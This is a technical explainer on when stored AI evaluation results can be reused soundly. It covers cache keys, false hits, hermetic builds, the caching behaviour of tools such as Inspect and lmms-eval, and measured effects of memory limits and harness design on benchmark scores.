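# Reusing AI evaluation results when harness and environment dependencies are hidden

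## What is stored, and when using it again is sound

An AI evaluation gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores its outputs. Laboratories use evaluations to compare model versions and decide what to release, and outside evaluators and auditors use them to check laboratories' claims. A run can take thousands of model calls, so the people who pay for it tend to keep the outputs and reuse them. Reuse is sound only if nothing that could affect the outputs has changed since the run, or if any such change is known not to matter. Many of the things that could affect them, such as the version of a library, the memory of the machine and the way a provider serves the model, often go unrecorded.

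Suppose laboratory A runs a benchmark of 100 coding tasks on a model. In each task, the model has to fix a small program so that it passes a set of tests. The model succeeds on 62 tasks, and A stores a score of 62%. Some months later, laboratory B wants to compare that score with its own model's, and an auditor wants to rely on it in an opinion on A's model. Neither wants to pay to run the benchmark again.

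### From task to total

The harness is the software that conducts the run. It sends tasks to the model, gives the model tools, manages its context (the part of the conversation the model sees), determines when the run ends and scores the outcome. The model's commands and the tests run in an environment, which includes files, installed packages, network access and limits on processor, memory and time. Coding harnesses commonly start a fresh environment for each task from a container image, a packaged file system that holds the libraries and programs the task needs.

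To run one of A's tasks, the harness starts the container and sends the model a prompt describing the task. The model responds with text and usually a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files or run a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits its repair or reaches a limit on steps or time. The full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool outputs is the trajectory of that attempt. The harness then runs the tests on the repaired program and records a verdict of pass or fail. (Where a task has no tests, a second model often acts as judge.) The 62% is the share of the 100 verdicts that are passes.

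Any of these outputs can be stored, and they differ a good deal in what a later user can do with them.

| Stage | Possible stored result | What its reuse saves | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing tasks | Task texts, starting files, container images | Writing or building the tasks | The whole run |
| Calling the model | A model response | One model call | The steps after it, and scoring |
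| Using a tool | A tool output | One command | The steps after it, and scoring |
| Finishing an attempt | The trajectory and the final files | The whole attempt | Scoring |
| Scoring | A verdict | Running the tests or the judge | Which tasks to count, and how |
| Adding up | The total, 62% | Everything | Nothing |

Evaluators get most of their savings by keeping responses and scoring them again. In one case from *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes a framework for large evaluations, a first run over 50,000 examples cost $127.50 in model calls. Three later rounds with changed metrics used only stored responses, so they made no model calls and each took under half a minute. Four full runs would have cost $510. Users of the *Convomem Benchmark* (2025), a test of memory in conversational systems, can likewise change the judge model or its instructions without rerunning the memory system,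 which is the slow part.

Stored responses can also be used to correct scoring errors. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a study of the software that serves models, the first scoring program accepted only the answer format requested in the prompt. In one arm of the experiment, it marked between 13 and 37 percent of responses wrong for their formatting alone. The researchers recomputed every score from the stored text without calling the models again, which would have been impossible if they had stored only the total scores.

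The savings from reuse are limited for agents, because a stored response applies only to the exact conversation that produced it. If A's harness now trims a long tool output at step three, the request at step four changes, and the stored responses from that step on no longer apply.

### A result as a function of its inputs

A tool that reuses results needs a rule for deciding whether a stored one answers a new request. The usual rule is a cache key: a set of inputs, normally passed through a hash function that turns them into a short fingerprint, which the tool compares with the fingerprints it already holds. The inputs in the key are the declared inputs. A's key might contain the task text, the model's name and the sampling settings. The result depends on more than that, and a simple formula keeps the parts separate:

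*y* = *f*(*d*, *h*, *ε*)

Here *y* is the result, *d* the declared inputs, *h* the inputs that the lookup does not use, and *ε* chance, mainly the random sampling by which a model picks each next word. For A's benchmark, *h* would include the library versions in the container, the number of processor cores and the provider's serving software. A laboratory may record some of these with the result without making them part of the key. The lookup does not use these recorded inputs, but a person can still compare them by hand. A hidden dependency is anything that can change the result but is neither declared nor recorded, so it cannot be compared at all.

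Reuse is sound when the new request has the same *d* and any difference in *h* leaves the distribution of *y* over repeated runs unchanged. The condition concerns the distribution because, with *ε*, two runs with identical inputs can score 62% and 60%. A stored result is one draw from that distribution. *ProofPaths* (2026), which describes a system for assessing students' reasoning with AI agents, treats reuse as keeping an earlier model output, without assuming that a fresh call would reproduce it. The system also includes a run identifier in the keys of its assessments, so that a deliberate repeat does not fetch the earlier output.

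### Hits, misses and false hits

On a hit, the tool finds a result stored under the new request's key and returns it. On a miss, it finds none and computes the result. A false hit occurs when the tool returns a stored result for a request whose true inputs differ from those that produced it, but whose key matches because the difference lies in *h*.

Suppose B wants verdicts on A's stored repairs under the current container image. One library in the image has changed since A's run, and three of the 62 repairs that used to pass would now fail. If the key contains a hash of the image's contents, the lookup misses, B runs the tests and gets 59%. If the key contains only the image's name, which its maintainers have since moved to the new version, the lookup returns A's old verdicts and B gets 62%. B will report this as a measurement of the new setup, because nothing in the result shows that it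 is wrong.

A miss does much less harm than a false hit. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examines a system that reuses answers to questions about documents. Its safety check sometimes rejects a good stored answer because the wording strays from the source, and generating the answer again costs a little money. Misses also raise the bill, so someone will eventually investigate them, whereas false hits lower it. *2.3.1 Hermeticity*, part of a handbook by the consultancy VirtusLab, makes a similar comparison for shared software build outputs, where a miss wastes time but a false hit spreads a bad result to everyone who uses the same store. If ten evaluation reports reuse the same wrong verdict, a reader may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

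Some false hits are harmless. If the changed library doesn't affect any of the 100 tasks, 62% is still correct. But the lookup compares only *d*, so it cannot distinguish harmless false hits from harmful ones.

### Caches inside the model server

Key-value caching and prompt caching have similar names but a different purpose. While a language model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate values, known as keys and values, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A server stores these in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token it generates. Prompt caching, also called prefix caching, extends this across requests, so a request with the same opening as an earlier one can start from the saved values. According to OpenAI's documentation, the model still generates a new response each time, identical requests may get different outputs, and the saved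 values last 24 hours at most. If A runs its benchmark with prompt caching on, it gets 100 fresh attempts at a lower price, whereas reusing 100 stored trajectories gives it no fresh attempts.

*Same Request, Different Answer* found that prompt caching, which is meant only to save computation, can also change the answer. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and a server that reuses a prefix adds in a different order. Occasionally the difference changes which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen. In an agent's trajectory, that token may be part of a command, and everything after the command can then change too.

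The researchers ran 80 multi-step tool-use episodes with prefix reuse on and off, sending one request at a time and always taking the most probable token. With reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token. With reuse on, the trajectories of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, differed from the recomputed ones in 37.4 percent of episodes at 16-bit precision and in 82.5 percent with the weights compressed to about four bits. On school mathematics problems, reuse changed whether an answer was correct in 20 of 1,300 comparisons, with 13 answers becoming correct and 7 becoming incorrect, so there was no detectable net change in accuracy. The models solved too few agent tasks to tell whether reuse affects success on them.

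The most useful finding for anyone storing results is that the cached path reproduced exactly when *Same Request, Different Answer* restored the state of the cache before each request. The variation between cached runs had looked like chance, but it came from a hidden input, the requests that the server had handled earlier. The boundary between *h* and *ε* therefore depends partly on how much someone has recorded.

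A fault in a key-value cache is as hard to see as a false hit. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small agents that repeat failed tool calls, reuses these caches to score many similar prompts. The researchers reasoned that a silent numerical fault would look just like a real effect, so they rescored a random sample without the cache and required the two sets of scores to agree closely.

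### The hermetic build

Software engineers had to share outputs safely well before language models existed. A build system turns source code into working programs through many small steps, and in a large company it would be wasteful for every engineer's machine to repeat steps that a colleague's machine has already done. In *Build Systems and Build Philosophy*, an account of practice at Google, Kuefler describes the whole system as a mathematical function that takes source files and tools such as the compiler and produces finished programs. Google's machines share these outputs through a common store. Kuefler writes that this works only if the inputs of each step can be determined so completely that the same inputs give exactly the same output on any machine.

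The documentation of Bazel, the open-source version of Google's build tool, defines a hermetic build system as one that always returns the same output for the same source code and configuration, because it isolates the build from other software installed on the host machine. Much of the isolation comes from a sandbox, a working area that contains only the files a step has declared, with network access restricted. A step that relies on anything else tends to fail when its author runs it. Without the sandbox, the step would succeed, and its output would go into the shared store with an undeclared dependency.

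The compiler is the standard example of a dependency that a build tool can miss. Boerop (2020) points out in *Implicit Dependencies in Build Systems* that Bazel implicitly uses whatever compilers and system libraries are on a developer's machine. The Bazel documentation on remote caching lists the consequence as a known issue. Two users with different compilers in a system directory wrongly share cache hits, because their steps have the same hash but different outputs. Kuefler credits Bazel with guaranteeing reproducible builds, but this issue shows that a tool designed around declared inputs can still produce a false hit. If the tests for one of A's tasks compile the repaired code, the compiler in the container image is the same kind of input.

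A container does not rule out hidden dependencies either. jyn.dev's *what is a build system, anyway?* treats sandboxing and hermeticity as independent properties, and gives Docker builds as an example of sandboxing without hermeticity. Boerop explains that building a Docker image nearly always depends on outside state that changes over time. Bazel's own sandbox also lets a program read an undeclared file by its full path.

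Tests that depend on a shared service have a related problem. VirtusLab describes a case at the design company Canva, where all the integration tests used one set of storage containers started before the run. The tests failed erratically when the containers were overloaded, and Canva had to run every test on every build, which easily took over 50 minutes. Once each test started its own containers inside the sandbox, Canva could store and reuse the results.

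How much of this carries over to an evaluation depends on the stage. Running tests on a stored repair is close to a build step, and the verdict will normally recur if there is no network access and the image is pinned (fixed to an exact version by the hash of its contents). A model call is much less like a build step because it samples at random and, if the model is hosted, runs on a provider's machines, which A cannot sandbox. VirtusLab's *6.2.1 How Remote Cache Keys Work* requires that declared inputs match the real ones and that repeated executions give the same bytes before groups share outputs. An evaluator can work towards matching declared inputs to real ones at every stage, but cannot require identical bytes wherever the model samples.

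### Across runs, across laboratories, in audits

Who reuses the result doesn't change the formula, but it does change who can inspect *h* and who bears the consequences if *h* contained something unexpected.

Reuse across runs happens within laboratory A. Its engineers rewrite the scoring code and apply it to last month's trajectories, or they change the instructions on ten tasks and keep the stored verdicts for the other 90. They can open the container image, read the logs, ask the colleague who launched the run, and rerun anything that looks odd. An error mainly wastes A's own work, but it also harms users if A releases a model because of a wrong score.

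Laboratory B is in a weaker position because it cannot inspect A's machines. It has only the 62% and whatever A sent with it, which is at best a run record, the document that accompanies a stored result and lists its declared and recorded inputs. If B's model scores 65% with a more generous time limit than A allowed, B may announce a three-point lead that was caused by the time limit, and B's comparison will be discredited when somebody notices. VirtusLab's advice to engineers who are about to share a cache also applies here. They should compare tool versions, declared inputs, settings and platforms, check that controlled runs give equivalent outputs, and treat any difference they cannot explain as unknown. Bazel's documentation adds that a team may want to let only its automated build system write to the shared store, but two competing laboratories have no such neutral machine between them.

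An auditor may see more than B, because A can show an auditor its logs and images under terms it would never offer a rival. But the auditor sees only what A chooses to show, and A benefits if the 62% score stands. The people who rely on the audit, such as a regulator or a customer deciding whether to deploy the model, can usually inspect nothing, yet they bear most of the harm if a hidden dependency has raised the score.

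## What evaluation tools compare before they reuse a result

Whether an input is declared or hidden depends on which tool performs the lookup. Documentation for seven tools describes what they compare. Five of them (Inspect, NeMo Evaluator, promptfoo, lmms-eval and Lighteval) store model responses, while waza and AI GO! store the outcome of a whole test case or task.

### Stored responses

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Caching*, Inspect's cache key has five parts: the model's name and the web address that serves it, the message history, the epoch number, the generation settings (such as temperature), and the tools the model may use. The message history is the whole conversation up to that call, including earlier tool outputs. An epoch is one pass through the tasks. If laboratory A runs its 100 coding tasks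 for five epochs, Inspect stores five separate responses to each opening prompt, and a later run retrieves all five.

Inspect's cache entries expire after a week by default, though users can set a different period or turn expiry off. Expiry limits how long Inspect can reuse outdated responses after a change that the cache key doesn't reflect, such as a new model behind an old name. UK AISI warns that many model names are aliases, which a provider can point to a newer version, and recommends using names that include a version date. If A uses an alias and the provider updates it the day after A's run, Inspect can keep returning the old model's responses for six more days.

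NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator has the simplest key. According to NVIDIA's *Caching*, the tool writes each request as JSON, a standard text format, with the fields in a fixed order, and hashes the text to get the key. If it already holds a response under that key, it reuses the response instead of calling the model. The key therefore covers exactly what the request contains, which in NVIDIA's example is a message, a temperature and a length limit. This design seems to have two weaknesses. The example request does not include the server's address, so two servers that receive identical requests and share a cache directory would share responses. It also does not number repeats, so a second attempt at a question would get the first attempt's response unless the request contained a seed or a counter.

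promptfoo, a tool for testing prompts and applications, deals with repeats by giving each one its own store. promptfoo's *Caching* lists the provider, the prompt, the provider's settings and any context variables as parts of the key. Entries expire after 14 days by default, and the tool does not store errors or empty responses. Running the same evaluation again returns the same set of repeats, so a user who wants new samples has to switch the cache off.

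lmms-eval, which tests models on images and video as well as text, stores only deterministic responses. According to lmms-eval's *Response Cache*, a request with a temperature above zero, or for more than one output, always goes to the model. For other requests the key contains the task's name, the example's identifier in the dataset, the generation settings and a task fingerprint, which is a hash of the task's configuration file. Each model has its own directory. When the model generates free text, the key does not contain the prompt. It relies on the identifier and the fingerprint to stand for it. If the maintainers of a dataset corrected an example but kept its identifier, the key would apparently still match, because it has no hash of the example's text or images.

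lmms-eval still documents an older cache that compares only the task name and example identifier within each model's directory. As documented, the cache would match a stored response to a new request even if the temperature or prompt had changed.

Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation toolkit, had a similar gap. Hugging Face's *Caching System* describes a cache organized by model name, a hash of the model's configuration, and task name. Changing the weights, numerical precision or generation settings starts a new cache, but the page lists nothing for the task's settings. A code change described in Lighteval's *MMLU Redux and Fixing the caching* added a hash of the task configuration so that users compare generations from the same version of a task. Before that, a user who edited a task's parameters could presumably have received answers to the old version.

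### Stored outcomes, with full and partial reuse

waza, a tool for testing AI agents, stores the outcome of each test case. pkg.go.dev's *cache* (2026), the reference page for version 0.21.0, gives the key as the benchmark's specification (including its graders), the definition of the test case, the model's identifier and hashes of the fixture files, the files that a test case starts from. Because waza hashes the contents of these files, an edit to one causes a miss even if its name stays the same. The package also has a function that flags benchmarks with non-deterministic graders, a group in which it counts the types called "behavior" and "prompt". A program can use the flag to avoid storing a verdict that another run of the grader might reverse.

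LatticeFlow's evaluation platform, AI GO!, stores more than the other tools in this section. LatticeFlow's *Caching* distinguishes full from partial reuse. Full reuse requires the same task, dataset version and run configuration, the same solver (the procedure that obtains answers from the model), and the same scorers, metrics and rules for acting on scores. The settings of each must also match, and so must the versions of any models that the solver and scorers use. If everything matches, the platform returns the stored samples, outputs, scores and metrics without recomputing anything.

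When only the scoring part differs, AI GO! reuses the samples and the solver's outputs and recomputes the rest. If A adds a metric to its benchmark, the platform rescores the 100 stored attempts without rerunning the solver. It does not reuse results from failed or cancelled tasks. Reuse is the default, but users can have the platform ignore stored results and can choose whether it saves new ones.

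Inspect can also reuse finished work without its response cache. UK AISI's *Eval Sets* describes batches of evaluations that resume when a user repeats the command, and UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes a retry that preserves the samples (single attempts at a task) that an interrupted run had completed. Since version 0.3.270, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), an eval set whose dataset has grown keeps its old samples and runs only the added ones. The same release changed how Inspect's f1 scorer counts repeated words, which can raise or lower scores. A user who scored 100 tasks with f1 before the upgrade and added 20 after it could therefore get an average over two scoring rules.

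| Tool | What it reuses | What the key contains | What the documented key leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect (response cache) | One model response | Model name and address, message history, epoch, generation settings, tools | Container image, code behind the tools |
| NeMo Evaluator | One model response | Hash of the request | Server address, repeat number |
| promptfoo | One model response | Provider, prompt, provider settings, context variables, repeat number | Model version behind an alias |
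| lmms-eval (current cache) | One response to one example | Model, task name, example identifier, generation settings, task fingerprint | Text and images of the example |
| Lighteval | Predictions on one task | Model name and configuration, task name and configuration | Contents of the dataset |
| waza | Outcome of one test case | Specification, test case, model identifier, contents of fixture files | Container image, model version behind an alias |
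| AI GO! | All results of one task | Versions of dataset and models; settings of solver, scorers, metrics and run | Contents of a container image, outside services |

### Immediate inputs and original inputs

The keys also differ in how far back they go. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2018) classifies build systems partly by how they decide whether a step needs to run. Some keep a trace, which records the hashes of the inputs a step used last time. A constructive trace also stores the step's output, so other machines can fetch it.

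Their example is a program built from two compiled files, which a compiler made from three source files. With constructive traces, a build system looks up the program by the contents of its immediate inputs, the two compiled files, so it must bring those up to date first. With deep constructive traces, it looks up the program by the contents of the three source files and ignores the compiled files. Bazel uses constructive traces, and the package manager Nix uses deep constructive traces.

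A deep trace saves work by letting the system fetch the finished program without making or downloading the compiled files. The longer journal version of *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) names two disadvantages. One is the loss of early cutoff. If a programmer adds a comment to a source file, the compiled file usually comes out the same, and a system with constructive traces can stop rebuilding there. A system with deep traces checks only the source files, so it finds no matching result to reuse.

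Deep traces also require every step to be deterministic. Mokhov and colleagues show why with a build that measures a program's speed, saves the measurements to a file, and turns them into a readable report. If someone deletes the measurements, the build system takes them again and gets slightly different numbers. It then looks up the report by its original input, the program, which has not changed, and fetches the old report, which was made from the deleted measurements.

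An evaluation is also a chain of steps. Its original inputs are the task text, the container image and the model. These lead to tool outputs and model responses, and then to the verdicts and the total. A response cache that compares the message history checks the immediate input of one model call, much like a constructive trace. A task-level cache that compares a declared specification checks only original inputs, much like a deep constructive trace. This comparison does not appear in the evaluation tools' documentation. Both it and the predictions below about what each kind of cache would do are inferences from the keys the documentation lists.

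Evaluations do not meet the condition of determinism because models sample at random. Suppose A keeps its total of 62 passes out of 100 in a task-level cache but deletes the trajectories to save space. When the auditor asks for the trajectories, A reruns the 100 tasks and gets 60 passes. If A still takes the total from the cache, it gives the auditor a score of 62% with trajectories that support 60%.

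### A moved tag, step by step

The two kinds of cache respond differently when maintainers move an image's name, or tag, to a version with a newer library, the change that gave B a false hit earlier. Suppose A has set its cache never to expire and runs its benchmark in March using the tag "stable". The maintainers move the tag in April, and A repeats the run in May with the same command. Three of the 62 repairs that passed in March would again fail under the newer library.

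With a response cache like Inspect's, one of the three affected tasks goes as follows:

1. The first request contains the instructions and the task, exactly as in March. The key matches, and the cache returns the stored response, which is a command to run the program.
2. The harness runs the command in a container made from the new image. The newer library produces an error message that did not appear in March.
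3. The harness adds this output to the conversation. The message history now differs from March, so the next lookup misses and the harness calls the model.
4. The model reads the error and writes a repair that suits the newer library. Every later request includes the changed output, so every later lookup misses too.
5. The harness runs the tests in the new image, and the repair passes.

In the other two affected tasks, the model did not use the library before submitting its repair. All the tool outputs match those from March, so the cache returns every response and the model submits the same repair. The response cache does not store verdicts, so the harness runs the tests in the new image, and both repairs fail. The library makes no difference in the remaining 97 tasks, and their verdicts do not change. The total is 60%, a fair score for the new image. The cache still saves model calls wherever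 the new image leaves the tool outputs unchanged, which is the counterpart of early cutoff.

A task-level cache makes a single comparison, and the task, dataset version, model, solver and scorers all match. The image appears in the specification, if at all, only as the word "stable", which also matches. The cache therefore returns 62% without starting a container. This is a false hit, and A's report for May will show a score two points higher than the new setup would have produced. waza and AI GO! both appear vulnerable to this error unless a user writes the hash of the image's contents into a setting that the tool compares.

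Partial reuse would give another score. Suppose A also added a metric in April, so AI GO! keeps the March outputs and recomputes the scores. If the scorer runs the tests in the new image, all three affected repairs fail and the total is 59%. The model never receives the new error message, so it cannot adapt its repair. None of the three totals shows by itself which image the model worked in and which one the tests used.

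Rebuilding a container image can change what a model is able to do, as with Inspect's computer tool, which lets a model operate a graphical desktop. UK AISI records in the notes to version 0.3.272 that two of the tool's mouse actions had always failed inside the container and work once the user has rebuilt the image. A model that relied on those actions could score differently before and after the rebuild, but a key that held only the image's name would be the same for both runs.

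A change in the harness also affects the two kinds of cache differently. Version 0.3.278 of Inspect corrected the order in which some tasks send text and images to the model, and UK AISI notes that baselines may shift on a rerun. The reordering changes the message history, so a response cache misses. A task-level cache would miss only if its key included the harness version, and none of the seven documented keys does. lmms-eval's key includes a version number, but that is the version of the cache format. When Mokhov and colleagues adapted their build tool, Shake, to share outputs between machines, they added the build script's version to every lookup so that outputs from an old script would never match.

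### What escapes both kinds of key

Neither kind of key changes when something alters the model's reply to an identical request. A provider can replace the weights behind a model name, compress them or update its serving software without changing the message history or the specification. Prefix reuse, which sometimes changed a model's answers in *Same Request, Different Answer*, also leaves the request unchanged.

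A response cache can mix two models in one trajectory. If the provider updates the model in the same month that the maintainers move the tag, the cache supplies the opening steps from the old model, and the new model continues after the first cache miss. The log still shows one model name throughout.

Reusing stored responses can also change the verdict when the harness stops each attempt after a fixed time. A model call may take a minute, while a stored response comes back almost at once. An attempt that ran out of time in March could therefore finish in May only because its early responses came from the cache. The verdict would then differ from that of a fresh run, even though every reused response was correct for its request.

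Expiry is the main documented protection against changes of this kind, but it is crude because it limits the age of a response without testing whether anything has changed. A one-week limit would not protect A from an update on the second day, and it would discard good responses from a model that stayed the same all year.

Software builds have the same kind of gap. Mokhov and colleagues doubt that any sandbox can capture every dependency, including the processor model and its internal code. They add that a missing dependency is more serious when build outputs are shared. When engineers build on their own machines, each produces the output at least once, so someone may notice a discrepancy. With a shared store, one machine may produce the output once and everyone else may copy it. Similarly, if B and the auditor both reuse A's stored responses, only A's run has generated any responses.

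The opposite problem occurs when a key includes details that don't affect the result. Mokhov and colleagues mention two engineers who have the same compiler in different directories, and a compiler that writes the current time into its output. In both cases, the machines repeat work they could have shared. Agents are prone to this problem because many commands print a time, a process number or the path of a temporary folder. Once such a detail enters the message history, every later lookup in that attempt misses, unless the evaluator has also stored the tool outputs. These misses eliminate most of the saving but don't make the score wrong.

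### Faults in the cache code

Caches do not always work as documented. Version 0.3.286 of Inspect, from October 2026, fixed two faults affecting caches that users had set never to expire. In some eval sets, these caches still expired after one week. A team that returned to its stored responses after ten days would have paid for new model calls, and its results would have come from two different dates. Inspect also gave the expiry as one week when it read such a setting back from a log. An auditor who relied on that could have concluded that no reused response was more than a week old, when some might have been months old.

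Until version 0.3.283, Inspect ran resumed eval sets in the sandbox recorded in the previous log, even if the task now specified another one. If A had corrected its container image after an interruption and then resumed, the remaining tasks would have run in the old image.

Inspect reuses earlier uploads to avoid sending the same file to Google twice. Before version 0.3.277, it recognised files by their bytes alone. This could produce a false hit, in which a file reached the model labelled with the media type of an earlier upload, for instance as the wrong kind of document. Inspect now compares the media type and the account as well.

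The same release fixed an error that a better cache key could not have prevented. When several requests to models run through the Hugging Face library arrived together, Inspect used the first request's model and settings for all of them. If the response cache was on, it presumably stored some of those responses under the name of a model that had not generated them. Upgrading corrects new responses, but the documented key does not include Inspect's version, so Inspect would still reuse the old ones until they expired or the user cleared the cache.

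## How the harness and the environment change a score

Several groups have measured how much a hidden dependency can change a score by changing one part of the setup while keeping the model and tasks the same. The effects ranged from differences around the fifteenth decimal place, when the Python version changed, to 37 points, when the harness changed.

Some of these differences are no larger than sampling error, the gap that chance alone can produce between two runs of the same setup. Researchers often check for this with a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the change had no effect.

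### Memory, processor and time

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out on a command line, such as compiling a large program. Version 2.0 recommends how much memory and processing power to provide for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company ran the benchmark on its own machines, the scores did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6 percent of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

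The cause was how the machines enforced the recommended amounts. Container software takes two memory settings, the amount it reserves for a container and the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had used the recommended amount for both, so a momentary spike could end an attempt. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the amount temporarily. Two laboratories can therefore report the same memory per task and still run different tests.

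Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, ranging from a strict limit at the recommended amounts (1x) to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | No detectable change (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between 1x and 3x, the extra memory removed spurious failures but hardly changed the score. Most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, because the agent was still exploring when it hit the memory limit and was not on its way to a solution.

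Above 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents that used the extra memory to solve tasks in ways the tighter limits had prevented, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some AI models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. A memory limit can favour one AI model over another, so adding a fixed correction to a stored score would not make up for a different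 limit.

Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard leads under three points until the configurations are documented and matched. Its own scores varied by just under two points over the moderate range of settings.

The effect is smaller when tasks need less memory. Anthropic repeated the experiment on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real open-source programs, using 227 problems with 10 attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points, and Anthropic gives no p-value. Laboratory A's small repairs probably resemble these tasks more than Terminal-Bench's. The effect went in the same direction for several Anthropic models, though its size varied, and Anthropic has not tested other companies' models rigorously.

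Time limits also affect scores in some configurations. Anthropic's staff have noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, though they have not measured this. The likely cause is that model servers respond more slowly when they are busy, which leaves an agent fewer steps before its time runs out.

### Calibrated limits in Terminal-Bench 4.0

Anthropic proposes that benchmarks state both memory settings for each task and choose them so that scores at the two settings differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended memory kept the difference within noise and cut infrastructure errors by about two-thirds.

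The Terminal-Bench maintainers adopted this method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose time, processor and memory limits that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the most capable models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 produces fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are model refusals or responses that exceed the length limit.

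Some attempts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time or output tokens. The model used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not enabled an option for longer outputs that might have helped. Because the same limit can affect some models and not others, a calibration may need repeating as new models appear.

Terminal-Bench now also tells users what to do with stored results when the benchmark changes. Its version numbers have three parts:

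- A change in the first number means rerun. It covers new tasks, edited prompts and different resources for the agent.
- A change in the second means regrade. It covers corrections to the tests or to a judge model, so users can keep the trajectories and score them again.
- A change in the third means reuse. It covers changes such as new documentation.

Version 4.0 changed the resources, fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, so results from 3.0 need a rerun.

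The reuse category has a weakness because it includes pinning a dependency whose version used to change. Pinning fixes the version from then on, but a stored result may come from an earlier version. Suppose a library in A's image changed in April and the maintainers pinned the new version in May. The numbering would permit reuse of A's verdicts from March, although they came from runs with the old library.

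### Three coding harnesses

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested whether the same model scores differently in different harnesses. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Each model's pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks.

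A paired bootstrap estimated the sampling error. It draws 50 tasks at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between two harnesses' scores on them. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the differences form a confidence interval. The interval included zero for every pair of harnesses except the one with the largest gap.

Only that gap is therefore larger than sampling error would usually produce, and it could still be due to chance. Three harnesses and two models give six comparisons, so the probability that at least one interval excludes zero by luck is well above 5 percent. Fifty tasks are too few to detect a difference of two or three points, so the other intervals do not show that the harnesses are equivalent.

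The number of tokens used per solved task varied far more than the pass rate, with some harnesses using up to 40 times as many as others. Each harness also had its own typical failures, which were the same for both models. For example, attempts in OpenHands-SDK often ran out of permitted turns, while those in OpenCode tended to get stuck in loops or run out of time.

B could perhaps use A's 62% as a rough estimate for a similar harness, but not A's costs. The estimate would also fail if B set a tight limit on tokens, turns or time, because a harness that uses more of these would reach the limit on tasks that a more efficient one finishes.

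### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so the model can use its earlier work. With the Standard harness, a model that discovers a rule of the game but does not write it down may have to discover it again.

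The two scores also come from different reasoning settings. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* lists high for the Provider Adapter and maximum for the Standard harness. Reasoning effort can't explain the gap, because Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with effort set to none. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

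Sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap of 37 points either. Even on a benchmark of 25 games, the standard error of a 62.7% score would be at most about 10 points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when OpenAI retained its reasoning and switched on compaction. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize measured the gap for Astra.

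The coding harnesses may have differed less because all three presumably carried the conversation over from step to step. The ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ in whether the model can build on its earlier reasoning, which matters a lot in a long game.

Journalists soon misused one of these scores. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW acknowledges making this mistake in its coverage. The error works like a false hit, because the scores shared a benchmark name but not a harness. When both models are run in the Standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92.

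### Live network access

A harness can depend on the internet without its user knowing. Kang and Yoo (2026), in *Budgeted Cache Repair for Cross-Context KV-Cache Reuse*, studied ways for cooperating agents to share key-value caches, using code released by an earlier project. In one benchmark, groups of agents answer multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. The code gives each agent a role from a list, and when an agent draws the role of Wikipedia searcher, the code fetches an article from the live site and adds it to the prompt. It doesn't store the article, and if the fetch fails, it inserts a placeholder.

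Kang and Yoo noticed the dependency when they repeated a measurement of how many more of 153 questions the agents answered correctly without cache sharing than with it. For groups of two, three, four and five agents, the differences were 12, 4, 9 and 6 questions in the first run and 7, 3, 4 and 11 in the second. The largest changes between runs were five questions, or 3.3 percentage points.

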